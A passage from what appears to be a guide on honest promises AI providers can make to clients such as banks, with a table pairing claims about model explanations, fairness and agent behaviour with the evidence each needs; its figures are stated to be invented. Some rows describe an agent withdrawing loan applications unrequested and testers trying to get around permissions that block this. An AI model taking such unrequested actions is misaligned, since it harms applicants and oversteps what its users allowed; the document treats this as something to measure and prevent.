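The safest promises are about the provider's own conduct, because the provider controls it. It can promise to save every input and output, keep old model versions available for reruns, give 60 days' notice of an update, and rerun any disputed case on request. A bank with these promises in its contract can check most of the provider's other claims itself.

A provider needs evidence that supports the specific promises it makes about the system. The figures in this table are all invented, either for the bank examples or for this table.

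| Promise | Evidence required | Conditions | Honest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These inputs most affected this score" | Attributions from the model in use that stay stable over repeated runs | One output, one model version and one baseline | "Compared with all past applicants, your postcode and debts raised your estimate most. This does not tell you what would happen if they changed." |
| "Changing this would change the result" | Runs of the whole system on the altered file, including any rules before or after the model | The same system, with everything else as stated | "With debts at 40% of your income or less, no missed payments and nothing else different, we would have approved you today." |
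| "The model does not use this attribute" | The list of inputs, tests that change only the attribute, and a comparison of outcomes between groups | Covers direct use, but not related information | "The model does not receive ethnicity. It does receive postcode, which is related to ethnicity in our area. We publish refusal rates for each group." |
| "It will behave this way in use" | Results from a random sample of recent use, with an upper limit, and a record of how earlier forecasts turned out | Similar users, and the same model, prompt and tools | "We found no unrequested withdrawals in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations. If use stays similar and we change nothing, we expect at most 3 in 10,000 from October to December. We will publish the result in January." |
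| "The agent did it because of this" | Reruns with and without the suspected cause | Copied tools and records that behave like the originals | "The agent withdrew the application in 18 of 50 reruns, and in 1 of 50 when we shortened the tool's reply." |
| "The explanations help staff predict the system" | An experiment on new cases, with a comparison group that gets no explanations | These staff, this model and similar cases | "Officers who had studied the scores predicted 75% of new decisions correctly, compared with 65% for those who had not." |
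| "The agent cannot do this" | Permissions that block the action, and attempts by testers to get around them | No flaw that the testers missed | "The agent has no permission to withdraw applications. Our testers tried for two weeks to get around this and did not succeed." |
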